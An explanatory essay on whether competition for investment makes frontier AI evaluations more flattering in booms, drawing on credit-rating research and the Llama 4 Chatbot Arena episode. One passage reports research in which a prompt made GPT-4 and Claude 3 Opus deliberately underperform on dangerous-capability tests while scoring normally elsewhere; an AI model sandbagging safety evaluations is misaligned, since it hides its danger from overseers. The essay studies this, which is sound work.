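# How competition for investment and talent biases evaluations of frontier AI in booms and downturns

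## What is evaluated, who does it, and why the market could matter

An evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is any structured test or judgement of what the system can do or how safe it is. The companies that train the most capable "frontier" systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publish evaluations with almost every new model and run many of the tests themselves. Customers use the results to choose a supplier, investors use them to value the companies, and governments have begun to use them to decide which models need stricter rules. Researchers have documented several cases in which published results made a model look better than it was. Results may be more flattering in a boom, when money is plentiful and rivals are racing, than in a downturn, but for AI this is still a hypothesis.

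### Benchmarks, danger tests, system cards and safety frameworks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. A typical one, GPQA Diamond, consists of hard multiple-choice questions in chemistry, physics and biology, which specialists wrote so that non-specialists would struggle even with a search engine. The score is the percentage of correct answers. It depends partly on the harness, the software that gives the model prompts, tools and memory during a test, and a better harness can raise it. Testers call the whole effort to bring out a model's best performance "elicitation".

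A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause serious harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy Benchmark does this indirectly, with multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions measure knowledge that an attacker would need, but not how much the model would actually help.

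When a developer releases a model, it reports the model's tests and safeguards in a system card. Anthropic's Claude 4 System Card, for example, covers Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. A safety framework is a standing policy that ties capability thresholds to required safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, calls for stronger protections if tests show that a model has reached a named level of dangerous capability. The test result therefore affects the developer's costs and release date, and the developer also interprets that result. Anthropic told investors in its filing for a stock-market listing that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

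### Who writes, runs, pays for and reads them

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 model releases in 2025. Industry accounted for 43.9% of the benchmarks' authors, academia for 39.0%, non-profit organisations for 10.1% and governments for 0.4%. For benchmarks published in 2025, the industry share was 49.3% and the academic share 33.0%. For benchmarks that Western developers highlighted, the industry share was 52.3% overall and 64.5% for those published in 2025.

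The paper describes this as a movement from academia to industry, but acknowledges in its limitations section that one year of announcements cannot show a trend or support direct comparisons between publication years. The sample includes only benchmarks that developers still chose to mention in 2025, so it omits industry benchmarks from 2021 that had dropped out of use and academic ones from 2025 that no developer had picked up yet. The percentages also count authors, so a paper with hundreds of them counts far more than a paper with five. These problems matter less for another finding, that developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they then reported their own models, and that more than half of those 36 dated from 2025.

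Who writes a test can affect its results even when everyone is honest. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which also promotes its authors' own testing platform, gives a simple example in which two models each solve half of all tasks in a field. If the test-maker keeps only tasks that model A solves and model B fails, A looks far better, though the two do equally well across the whole field.

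The capability results that developers announce usually come from tests they ran themselves. For risk, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes tests by the developer, by its contractors, and by third parties with no commercial or contractual tie to it. Even third parties need the developer's permission and access to the model. Here, "independent evaluator" means an organisation that tests a system and does not belong to its developer. The term does not imply that the organisation is independent in practice.

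Developers pay for their own tests and contractors, while universities, non-profit organisations and companies fund other benchmarks. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) give an economic reason why outside funding tends to fall short. They assume that the maker of a good benchmark captures only a fraction of its value to everyone who relies on AI scores, and it follows that the maker invests less than would be best for society. If this assumption holds, developers have a reason to fill the gap because they gain from a favourable test in other ways.

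Evaluations of AI models have several kinds of readers. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* awards Anthropic points for disclosure based on its system card. Under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models pose systemic risk. For investors, the financial-data company PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic 9.0 for "moat durability" (how well it can hold off rivals), and cited a coding benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%. Customers can also try a model themselves. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi writes that people disliked Opus 4.8 and some related models, and links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to weaker practical quality. That is one commentator's reading, but it suggests that a high score may impress analysts for longer than it impresses users. Researchers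 choosing an employer presumably look at the same rankings, though there is little evidence on this.

A European Commission research group had already gathered complaints about these commercial ties in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024. According to the group, companies use capability benchmarks as marketing, to attract customers and investors and to show their products beating competitors. Many benchmarks come from industry and favour tasks with a high economic reward. Careful evaluation also takes effort away from releasing the next model, so developers have little incentive to look for weaknesses in their own work. The review explains how bias could arise but cannot show how often it does, because the group deliberately collected papers that criticise benchmarks.

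### Two directions of bias

An evaluation flatters a developer if it overstates a model's capabilities or understates its danger. The same weak test can therefore hurt the developer when used to measure capabilities and help it when used to measure danger.

Suppose a developer gives its testers two days, a crude harness and one attempt per task. The model scores below its real ability on GPQA Diamond, and the developer has a strong commercial reason to improve the test. The same model also fails a simulated cyberattack and looks harmless, but the developer has no commercial reason to try harder on that test. Leaked test questions raise scores on both kinds of test, which helps sell the model but makes it look more dangerous than it is.

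This scheme has two complications. First, Ren and colleagues, as summarised by Eriksson and colleagues, found that scores on some tests labelled "safety" mostly rise with general capability, so a developer can present an ordinary gain in capability as progress in safety. Second, apparent danger can be good advertising, so a developer might want to look powerful to investors and harmless to regulators at the same time. Baack and colleagues point out that a high GPQA Diamond score can be taken as a sign that a model has outpaced human oversight, which supports a story about superhuman systems.

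### Four routes from competition to bias

Selective reporting is the easiest way to bias an evaluation. A developer runs several models, settings or tests and publishes the favourable results. In the 2025 announcements, 63.2% of the benchmarks were reported by only one developer, so readers could rarely compare rivals on the same test. This could reflect cherry-picking, or companies building for different customers. None of the 231 benchmarks addressed bias, harm or safety, which developers usually cover in system cards. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) notes that disclosure there can also be selective.

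One way to look for the effect is to measure the reporting gap, which is a developer's self-reported score minus an independent score for the same model on the same test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites work by Mai and Liang (2024), who found that third-party scores are often substantially lower than developers' own. Bias may not explain the whole gap. Developers often use nonstandard prompts, and they may know better how to get good results from their own model, in which case the independent score is too low.

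Developers can also tune a model to the test. The crudest form is contamination, where the training data includes test questions or answers, and it can happen by accident. In 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor gave GPT-4 easy problems from the programming site Codeforces. The model regularly solved problems posted before 5 September 2021 but none posted later, which suggests it relied more on memory than skill. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a subtler form, in which developers pick training examples that closely resemble the test items without copying them.

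There is evidence against both routes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares estimates of model capability from benchmarks that frontier developers report with estimates from benchmarks they do not report, and finds no statistically significant sign of tuning or strategic reporting. This should count against any claim that the scores are wholly uninformative. It is weaker evidence against a bias that all developers share, because the method also estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the scores. If every developer inflated its results on a benchmark by the same amount, the benchmark would probably just look easier.

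The more likely problem with safety tests is too little time or too little elicitation. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic acknowledged in its share-sale filing that new models could arrive too fast to leave enough time to evaluate and safeguard them. It also warned that its safety measures could slow its gains relative to less constrained competitors. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* quotes that warning and reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the last quarter's revenue. When products age this quickly, each week of testing before release takes up a noticeable share of a model's best selling period. However, companies must disclose such risks to investors, and the disclosures do not establish that Anthropic cut any test short.

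Poor elicitation can also be deliberate. Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that a simple prompt could make GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus do badly on dangerous-capability evaluations without lowering their scores on harmless ones. Their experiment is not evidence that any developer has done this.

Outside evaluators might correct all this, but they too depend on the developers for access, money and jobs, and can feel that pressure without being threatened. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who receives access and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing it or facing legal threats. Because money can also influence evaluators, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) advises them to refuse payments that depend on the outcome and to avoid significant commercial ties. Few people can do this work, and the developers are hiring them.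 *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts in the field hold shares in frontier AI companies. It recommends that a lead auditor own no shares in the company being audited and that people moving between developers and auditors observe a waiting period.

### Constant and cyclical bias

All four routes could operate at the same strength in good times and bad, in which case the bias would be constant. A cyclical bias changes in size or direction between booms and downturns, and economists have measured one in credit ratings. The hypothesis for AI is that, for comparable models and tests, developers' published results overstate capability and understate danger by more in a boom than in a downturn.

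Esposito and Zhang write a benchmark score as s = q + ξ + ε/B, where q is the model's true quality, ξ a systematic bias, ε random noise and B the validity of the benchmark. In their model, B falls as a benchmark ages, which makes the scores noisier. The hypothesis is that the average ξ is larger in a boom. Invented scores on a capability benchmark, in per cent, illustrate the pattern to look for. The later model is better, so its true score is higher.

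| Case | Market | True score | Self-reported score | Independent score | Reporting gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant bias | Boom | 60 | 66 | 60 | 6 |
| Constant bias | Downturn | 70 | 76 | 70 | 6 |
| Cyclical bias | Boom | 60 | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Cyclical bias | Downturn | 70 | 73 | 70 | 3 |
| Cyclical bias, evaluator under pressure | Boom | 60 | 70 | 67 | 3 |
| Cyclical bias, evaluator under pressure | Downturn | 70 | 73 | 70 | 3 |

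With a constant bias, every self-reported score is 6 points too high, and a reader who knows this can subtract 6. The right correction for a cyclical bias changes with the market, so a reader who learned it in the downturn will trust the boom scores too much. In the last pair of rows, the developer exaggerates exactly as before, but the evaluator, who depends on the developer for access or income, now overstates the boom score too. The reporting gap stays at 3, which hides the cycle. On a dangerous-capability evaluation, a flattering developer reports a score below the independent one, so the signs reverse and the gap is negative.

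Real data are also harder to interpret because test questions leak into training data as a benchmark gets older. If a boom coincides with those years, the bias will grow along with the boom even though the market did not cause the bias.

A rival prediction is that firms short of money exaggerate more in a downturn. In a boom, a developer can raise funds on a merely good result. When funding dries up, the next score may decide whether the company survives, and a company that would otherwise fail loses little if someone later exposes the exaggeration. Cuts to testing budgets could weaken safety evaluations at the same time. AI companies' large fixed costs would strengthen the effect. According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it owes however its business is doing. But it also had $131 billion on hand, by thezvi's reading of the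 filing, so a fall in the market would not immediately leave it short of cash.

Both predictions could be right, because one depends on market sentiment and the other on the individual firm's cash position. In the same downturn, a developer with ample cash might exaggerate less while one short of cash exaggerates more, and an average over the two could show no change.

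## Credit ratings from 1990 to 2007: a bias over the cycle that has been measured

Before a company borrows from the public by selling bonds, it usually asks a credit rating agency to judge how likely it is to repay. Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch dominate this business. Their ratings run from AAA for the safest borrowers down to D for those that have defaulted, or failed to pay what they owe. The agencies have used similar letters through several booms and recessions, and investors eventually learn which borrowers defaulted. Economists can therefore test whether credit ratings become more flattering when markets are good, which nobody has yet established for assessments of AI.

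### The issuer pays

Under the issuer-pays arrangement, a borrower (the issuer) pays an agency to rate its bonds. The agency charges one fee when the bonds go on sale and then an annual fee until the issuer has paid them off. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) describes the leverage this gives the issuer, which typically pays only if it lets the agency publish the rating and can ask another agency if it dislikes the first one's opinion. Regular customers can negotiate the fee, and some of them bring in a lot of work. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the business in a sample of deals in subprime mortgage securities, which pool home loans to borrowers with weak credit.

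Regulation has made it difficult for investors to ignore ratings they distrust. In 1975 the SEC created a category of officially recognised agencies, and regulators tied capital and investment requirements to those agencies' ratings. The rules also kept newcomers out. Moody's tripled its profits between 2002 and 2006 as the market in mortgage securities grew.

There is evidence that Moody's gave more generous ratings to the kinds of debt that earned it more revenue. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* compares default rates across kinds of debt that Moody's gave the same grades between 1980 and 2010. Public finance bonds, which consistently brought in the smallest share of Moody's revenue, defaulted much less often than other kinds of debt with the same grade. A summary in the Review of Finance of research on this pattern reports that it persists after controlling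 for when the bonds were issued, so bad luck with timing is unlikely to explain it. But a bias that differs between kinds of debt could still be the same size every year.

AI developers have similar leverage over outside evaluators, who need a developer's permission to test its model. But developers also evaluate their own models, whereas bond issuers do not normally rate their own bonds. An outside AI evaluator may also receive access to a model but no fee. The most important difference for measurement is that a bond has a market price from its first day and either defaults or does not. A claim that a model is safe has no price, and may go unchallenged for years because nobody capable of causing harm with the model has tried.

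### Fees now, reputation later

The agencies have long argued that their reputation keeps them accurate. If bonds to which an agency gave top ratings default, investors stop trusting the agency, and issuers stop paying for its ratings. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro (2013), in *Ratings quality over the business cycle*, accept that reputation matters and show mathematically why it restrains an agency less in a boom.

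In the model in the working paper, Bar-Isaac and Shapiro (2010), an issuer brings the agency one investment each period, which is good with probability *g*. Good investments never default, and bad ones default with probability *p*. The agency hires an analyst who recognises every good investment but only some of the bad ones. Higher wages buy a better analyst, though each extra dollar buys less improvement than the one before. The agency earns a fee *F* for a good rating and nothing for a bad one.

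Investors cannot see how much the agency spends on analysts. They trust it until an investment with a good rating defaults, and then they never trust it again, so its income stops. Let *V* be the present value of the profits it would lose. When the agency catches a bad investment, it gives up the fee *F* and avoids a probability *p* of losing *V*. Each catch is therefore worth *pV* − *F*. Since a share 1 − *g* of investments are bad, the agency raises wages until

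(1 − *g*) × (*pV* − *F*) × (increase in the chance of a catch per extra dollar of wages) = 1.

A profit-seeking rating agency increases its spending on analysts' wages until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar. In a boom, fees are higher, so the agency gives up more money each time it catches a bad investment. There are also fewer bad investments to catch, and its mistakes are less likely to come to light because fewer investments default. Banks also compete for analysts, so a dollar of wages buys less skill. Each of these changes leads the agency to spend less on accuracy.

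Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency values its future business at $4 million and can hire either a careful analyst, who catches every bad investment, or one who costs $100,000 less and misses half of them. In a downturn 40% of investments are bad, so with the cheaper analyst the agency gives a good rating to a bad investment 20% of the time. A fifth of those default, which gives the agency a 4% risk of losing the $4 million, an average loss of $160,000. It also collects an average of $40,000 in fees that it would not have earned with the careful analyst. The careful analyst is therefore worth $120,000 more to the agency than the cheaper one, which exceeds the $100,000 difference in cost.

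| Market | Fee | Bad investments | Share of bad ones that default | Extra cost of careful analyst | Value of careful analyst | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downturn | $200,000 | 40% | 20% | $100,000 | $120,000 | Careful |
| Only the fee changes | $400,000 | 40% | 20% | $100,000 | $80,000 | Cheaper |
| Only defaults change | $200,000 | 40% | 10% | $100,000 | $40,000 | Cheaper |
| Only analysts' pay changes | $200,000 | 40% | 20% | $150,000 | $120,000 | Cheaper |
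| Only the share of bad investments changes | $200,000 | 20% | 20% | $100,000 | $60,000 | Cheaper |
| Boom: everything changes | $400,000 | 20% | 10% | $150,000 | $0 | Cheaper |

The example keeps the future business at $4 million in every row, as in the basic version of the model, where the state of the market today doesn't affect its state tomorrow. If the agency expected the higher fee to last, its future business would be worth more. At $5 million, the careful analyst in the second row would be worth $120,000 again, and the agency would hire her. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro find the same in general. When conditions never change, a higher fee can make ratings either more or less accurate. The gap in accuracy between booms and downturns can shrink when they tend to persist, and it widens when they tend to alternate quickly. An agency is therefore most tempted to exploit its reputation when its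 earnings are unusually high and it expects them to fall soon.

The model's results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that analysts never mistake a good investment for a bad one, so any loss of accuracy makes ratings more flattering. The second is that a single default ruins the agency, although the real agencies kept their dominant position after the failures of Enron in 2001 and WorldCom in 2002. The model doesn't require anyone to lie, because an agency that simply spends too little on analysis will produce the same pattern.

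There is little evidence on analyst staffing at the rating agencies. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro knew of no systematic study, but they quote two accounts. In October 2006 an S&P employee complained in an internal email of "severe understaffing" and worsening analysis, even though revenue looked healthy. The *New York Times* later reported that banks such as Goldman Sachs had offered million-dollar pay packages to people who earned far less at the agencies. In Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's model, the effect of scarce analysts becomes uncertain with two agencies. Scarcity also lowers the quality of the rival's ratings, so the rival is more likely to fail and leave the whole market to the survivor, which gives each agency a reason to be careful. High fees, few defaults and few bad investments still reduce accuracy with two agencies. AI evaluators also compete for staff with richer employers, but the model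 does not firmly predict how this affects accuracy when there are several evaluators.

### Trusting investors and shopping for ratings

Bar-Isaac and Shapiro use a simple model of investors. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012) model an agency that wants business, issuers who buy only favourable ratings, and two types of investors. "Trusting" investors, who might be pension fund managers whose pay depends little on how the investments turn out, take ratings at face value. "Sophisticated" investors understand that the agency may have reasons to exaggerate.

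Bolton and colleagues assume that a good rating persuades trusting investors to buy two units of an investment instead of one. The issuer will pay for this extra demand, so the agency can charge more when more investors are trusting. The agency exaggerates the investment's quality if the fee exceeds the expected damage to its reputation. In a boom, investors have less reason to do their own research, so more of them trust the rating and the agency can charge a higher fee. Few defaults occur to expose a bad rating, so the expected damage to the agency's reputation is also smaller.

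Shopping can mislead investors even if every agency is honest. Suppose two agencies assess the same bond with imperfect methods, and one rates it good while the other rates it bad. The issuer buys the good rating and leaves the other unpublished, so trusting investors see only a favourable opinion. More agencies give the issuer more chances to find a good rating, which is why two agencies can serve the market worse than one in this model. A developer that runs several tests and publishes only the best result has the same advantage without a second assessor.

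Corporate bond data support the idea. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* (2019) estimates how generous each agency tends to be towards a given firm and finds that new bonds are more likely to carry ratings from the generous ones. The pattern is strongest for bonds with only one rating. Issuers also often delay the less favourable ratings until after they have sold the bonds. Bonds with flattering ratings were more likely to be downgraded or default later, but investors had demanded higher interest on them from the start, so many buyers were less trusting than those in the model. Inflated ratings can still leave investors less able to tell borrowers apart, even when investors know about the inflation and try to allow for it. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* shows this in a simple model with one agency that issuers pay and another that investors pay.

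One proposed remedy is for agencies to charge issuers in advance, whatever the rating turns out to be. The three large agencies agreed to do this in a deal with Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, this removes the agency's reason to exaggerate, but it does not stop issuers from hiding bad ratings. They would therefore also require agencies to disclose every rating that an issuer requests. They acknowledge that an agency with a guaranteed fee has less reason to invest in good methods, so they suggest outside oversight of those methods as well.

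### Three tests on corporate bonds

These models explain why a boom bias might exist. *Is There a "Boom Bias" in Agency Ratings?* (Dilly and Mählmann, 2016) tests whether it does. According to the abstract in Dilly (2014), *Three Essays on Rating Quality*, the sample contains almost 10,000 US corporate bonds issued publicly between 1990 and 2007. Ordinary corporate bonds are simpler than mortgage securities and have a longer record, so mistakes in rating them should be harder to hide.

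The first test compared credit ratings with bond spreads. A spread is the extra interest that a bond pays compared with a safe government bond, and investors demand a larger one when they think default is more likely. Ratings and spreads therefore both reflect judgments about the risk of default. During booms, the agencies' initial ratings were systematically more optimistic than the spreads implied. Investors often become optimistic in booms too and accept smaller spreads, which should, if anything, make a boom bias in the ratings harder to detect.

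Dilly and Mählmann also followed the bonds after the sale. Bonds rated in a boom were later downgraded more heavily, and the 2014 abstract adds that boom ratings predicted default poorly. This evidence is harder to interpret, because a recession often follows a boom and can damage companies that deserved their original ratings. Even an honest agency would then have to downgrade many bonds rated in the boom.

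The comparison with Egan-Jones deals with much of this problem. Investors pay Egan-Jones for its ratings, so it does not need to please issuers. It assessed companies in the same economy and could not foresee the next recession any better than its competitors. The conventional agencies' ratings were inflated in booms relative to those from Egan-Jones.

Dilly and Mählmann describe their benchmark, Egan-Jones, as free of conflicts, which may be too generous. Fazeli (2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields. Some investors are allowed to hold only well-rated bonds, or must set aside more capital for poorly rated ones, so they benefit when a bond that pays high interest gets a good rating. An agency that depends on these investors therefore has a reason to be lenient. If Egan-Jones became more lenient in booms, the comparison would understate the other agencies'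 bias, just as an AI evaluator under pressure can hide a developer's exaggeration.

Dilly and Mählmann attribute the bias to the agencies' conflicts of interest because none of the other explanations they tested accounted for the results. These included changes in companies' creditworthiness, changes in rating standards, competitive pressure and the supply of bonds. The boom bias is better established than this explanation for it. Analysts could simply have shared the optimism of the time, although Egan-Jones analysts would then probably have shared it too. The sample is also less informative about cycles than the number of bonds suggests, because the United States had only two recessions between 1990 and late 2007. A thousand bonds from the same boom provide a lot of evidence about that boom but little about the next one.

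Bond investors' reactions provide separate evidence. Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam (2018), in *The Rules of the Rating Game*, found that rating changes gave the market little information when the economy was booming and regulation favoured well-rated securities. They were more informative in downturns, when bonds were also hard to trade. This fits the prediction that ratings become less accurate in booms, but it does not show whether they were too high.

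### New ratings and stale ones

S&P has said that it aims to rate "through the cycle", meaning that a temporary peak or slump should not change a company's rating. Amato and Furfine (2003), in *Are credit ratings procyclical?*, tested this with S&P's ratings of US companies from 1981 to 2001. They predicted each company's rating from its size, stock-market risk, profit margin, debts and ability to cover its interest payments, then checked whether adding the state of the economy improved the prediction.

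In the full set of 10,144 annual observations, Amato and Furfine found little sign that S&P gave companies with the same measured finances better ratings in booms. The estimates leaned slightly the other way, with somewhat worse ratings in good times. But S&P cannot re-examine every company continuously, and many of these ratings may have been old ones it had not revisited. Amato and Furfine therefore repeated the analysis on 2,353 cases in which S&P had just issued or changed a rating. In these cases, companies with the same measured finances received better ratings in booms and worse ones in downturns.

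The result only compares booms with downturns, so it cannot show whether S&P was too generous in booms, too harsh in downturns, or both. A company's prospects may also improve in a boom in ways its accounts do not yet show, which could justify a better rating. An agency that expected present conditions to continue would produce the same pattern even if fees had no influence on its ratings.

S&P also became stricter over the years, so much so that a typical AA company with unchanged finances would have been rated A after about seven and a half years. Amato and Furfine had to separate this drift from the effect of the business cycle. Otherwise, ratings in a late boom could have looked less generous than ratings in an early one simply because S&P had tightened its standards in between.

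Ratings filter out some of the cycle. In *Can rating agencies look through the cycle?*, Löffler estimated companies' default risk from market data, split it into a long-run trend and temporary movements, and found that ratings help to identify the trend. This is compatible with Amato and Furfine's result, since an agency can disregard part of a boom and still overreact to the rest.

### Did competition between agencies make ratings worse?

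Fitch was for a long time a small third agency beside S&P and Moody's, and its growth gave economists a way to study competition. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, measured competition by Fitch's market share. According to Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's summary of an earlier draft, where Fitch's share increased, ratings rose and their correlation with bond yields weakened. Higher and less informative ratings are what one would expect if agencies competed for issuers by being lenient.

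Fitch's growth was not random, however. It may have been fastest in industries where companies were becoming safer, or where something else the researchers could not observe was raising ratings. Economists call this problem endogeneity. When Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) responded to Becker and Milbourn by controlling for unobserved differences between industries, they no longer found a relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann found that Fitch's ratings mainly served as tiebreakers when S&P and Moody's disagreed.

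In theory, competition can either raise or lower what a rating agency spends on accuracy. A single agency can gain more in fees from leniency today than a competing agency can, but it also has more future profit to lose. In an example by Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, if a dollar next period is worth 95 cents today, a single agency spends 0.463 units on accuracy and each of two competitors spends 0.334. If it is worth 90 cents, the single agency spends less than each competitor, 0.106 units compared with 0.142.

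The boom bias does not depend on who is right about Fitch. Dilly and Mählmann found it after considering competitive pressure as an alternative explanation, and Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's model produces it with one agency or two. It remains unclear whether adding agencies makes ratings worse, but the dispute offers no good evidence that it makes them better. Fitch's growth also changed competition between rating agencies, whereas competition between AI developers is more like competition between bond issuers, which Fitch's market share does not measure.

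### Mortgage securities before and after the crash

The most notorious ratings of the period were in structured finance. An arranger pools many loans and sells claims on the payments in layers called tranches. Holders of the top tranche are paid first, so that tranche usually receives a AAA rating. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is built the same way from bonds or from tranches of earlier deals.

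Griffin and Tang, whose study Bar-Isaac and Shapiro discuss, compared the agencies' published CDO ratings with the results of the agencies' own models. The agencies had adjusted the results, nearly always in the issuer's favour. The adjustment to the size of the AAA tranche grew from 6% in 2003 to 18.2% in 2007, and larger adjustments were followed by more downgrades. Across the whole sample, from 1997 to 2007, 98.6% of AAA tranches failed to meet the agencies' own stated AAA standard. The ratings therefore seem to have been too high for a long time, and increasingly so as the boom went on. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery similarly found that the quality of mortgage-security ratings declined between 2005 and mid-2007.

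All this happened in one boom, while the products were changing. The deals most likely to disappoint were those with many interest-only or poorly documented loans, which are difficult to evaluate in any market. The findings also do not automatically apply to corporate bonds. deHaan (2016) points out in *Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings* that separate departments of the agencies rate corporations, with different economics and incentives.

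The crash did not settle whether fees had caused the exaggeration. Demand for ratings of new structured products dried up as the crisis hit, as Bar-Isaac and Shapiro note, and the agencies downgraded large numbers of existing securities from 2007 onwards. An agency with little new business to win has less reason to be lenient, so the downgrades fit an explanation based on fees. But the mortgages were going bad at the same time, so an honest agency would have downgraded the securities too. S&P may simply have misjudged how badly the mortgages would perform. Its president, Deven Sharma, told Congress in October 2008 that the agency's historical data and assumptions had led it to underestimate the severity of events (quoted in Bolton and colleagues).

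## Chatbot Arena and Llama 4: choosing the best of many results

AI developers can shop for a favourable rating much as bond issuers do. Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks models by visitors' votes. Developers can test several unreleased versions of a model there, see the ratings in private and then decide which version to launch. Meta tested 27 versions in early 2025. That April it advertised a second-place ranking for its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, but the version ranked second was not the one the public could download.

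### How votes become a rating

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Chatbot Arena, and LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* dates the launch to May 2023. The operators later renamed the site LMArena and then Arena. A visitor types a question, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Visitors ask whatever they like, so there is no fixed list of questions to leak into a model's training data.

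Counting the share of battles each model wins would favour models that had met weak opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that is also common in sport. It gives each model *i* a strength π*ᵢ* and sets the chance that *i* beats *j* at

P(*i* beats *j*) = π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*).

The site's software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. If model A beats B in 60% of their battles and B beats C in 60% of theirs, the odds are 1.5 to 1 each time, so A should beat C at odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time, even if A and C never meet. The published rating is a logarithm of the strength, scaled so that a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of battles, and a lead of 10 points only about 51%.

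The ratings depend on a fair sample of votes, and the sample is no longer fair if a developer can discard a model's bad results and keep its good ones. The votes also measure preference, and a visitor may prefer a long, friendly answer to a correct one.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. It announced that "an experimental chat version" of Maverick had a rating of 1417 on the Arena. That placed it second, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). In the fine print, Meta described the tested version as "optimized for conversationality". The second place had impressed the independent researcher Simon Willison, but he told The Verge that the score was worthless to him because he could not use the model that had earned it.

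The Arena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customised for human preference. Their statement, which Willison (2025) quoted on 8 April, also announced the release of more than 2,000 of its battles and a test of the downloadable version. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the long, heavily formatted answers and frequent emoticons in those battles. When the operators adjusted statistically for length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second to fifth. On 12 April the downloadable version ranked 32nd. The difference in rank makes the gap in performance look larger than it was, because neighbouring models were often separated by tiny margins.

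In an anonymous post quoted in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*, someone who claimed to have resigned over the matter made the more serious accusation that company leaders had suggested mixing benchmark test sets into the model's later training. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at Meta, answered that this was "simply not true and we would never do that" and blamed the uneven quality on outside services that were still setting the models up. Some of the poor independent scores did have an innocent cause in the format of the models' answers. The testing firm Artificial Analysis raised Scout's overall score from 36 to 43 once it accepted answers in the form "The best answer is A", though Maverick's rose only from 49 to 50.

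In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. LeCun was a senior insider, but The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he had recently said he had almost nothing to do with the company's language models after the first Llama. He was also leaving to start a company with a rival approach, and was openly critical of his new boss.

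Meta's own statements establish that it advertised an Arena rating for one version and released another. The claim that it did something similar on other benchmarks rests on LeCun and on Fortune (2026), which reports that Meta later admitted using unreleased versions tuned for specific tasks. The claim that Meta trained on test questions is unverified, and Meta denies it. *The Benchmark Trap* refers to the "admitted manipulation" of Llama 4's results, a description that fits the Arena rating but not the training claim.

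### Who could test in private, and who got the votes

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of private testing on the Arena. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the site. They disclose this and say they began asking questions in November 2024 because one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in unusually few battles. The organisers then told them that some developers were testing several versions privately.

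The study covers 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It draws on about two million battles, mostly from records the Arena had published. To find the private models, the researchers also collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025, including anonymous models' answers about their identity. They counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google. Amazon had the next largest number, the start-up Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. Cohere had four, which it submitted for the study. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images, for a total of 43.

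These counts are probably too low, since they cover only three months and some of the site's leaderboards. Singh and colleagues suspect the practice began earlier. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and another Google model replaced that one on the 21st. Google could hardly have built a new model in a week, so it was presumably testing several at once. The researchers could not see the private ratings, so their study does not show how Meta's 27 versions scored or how much Meta gained by choosing among them.

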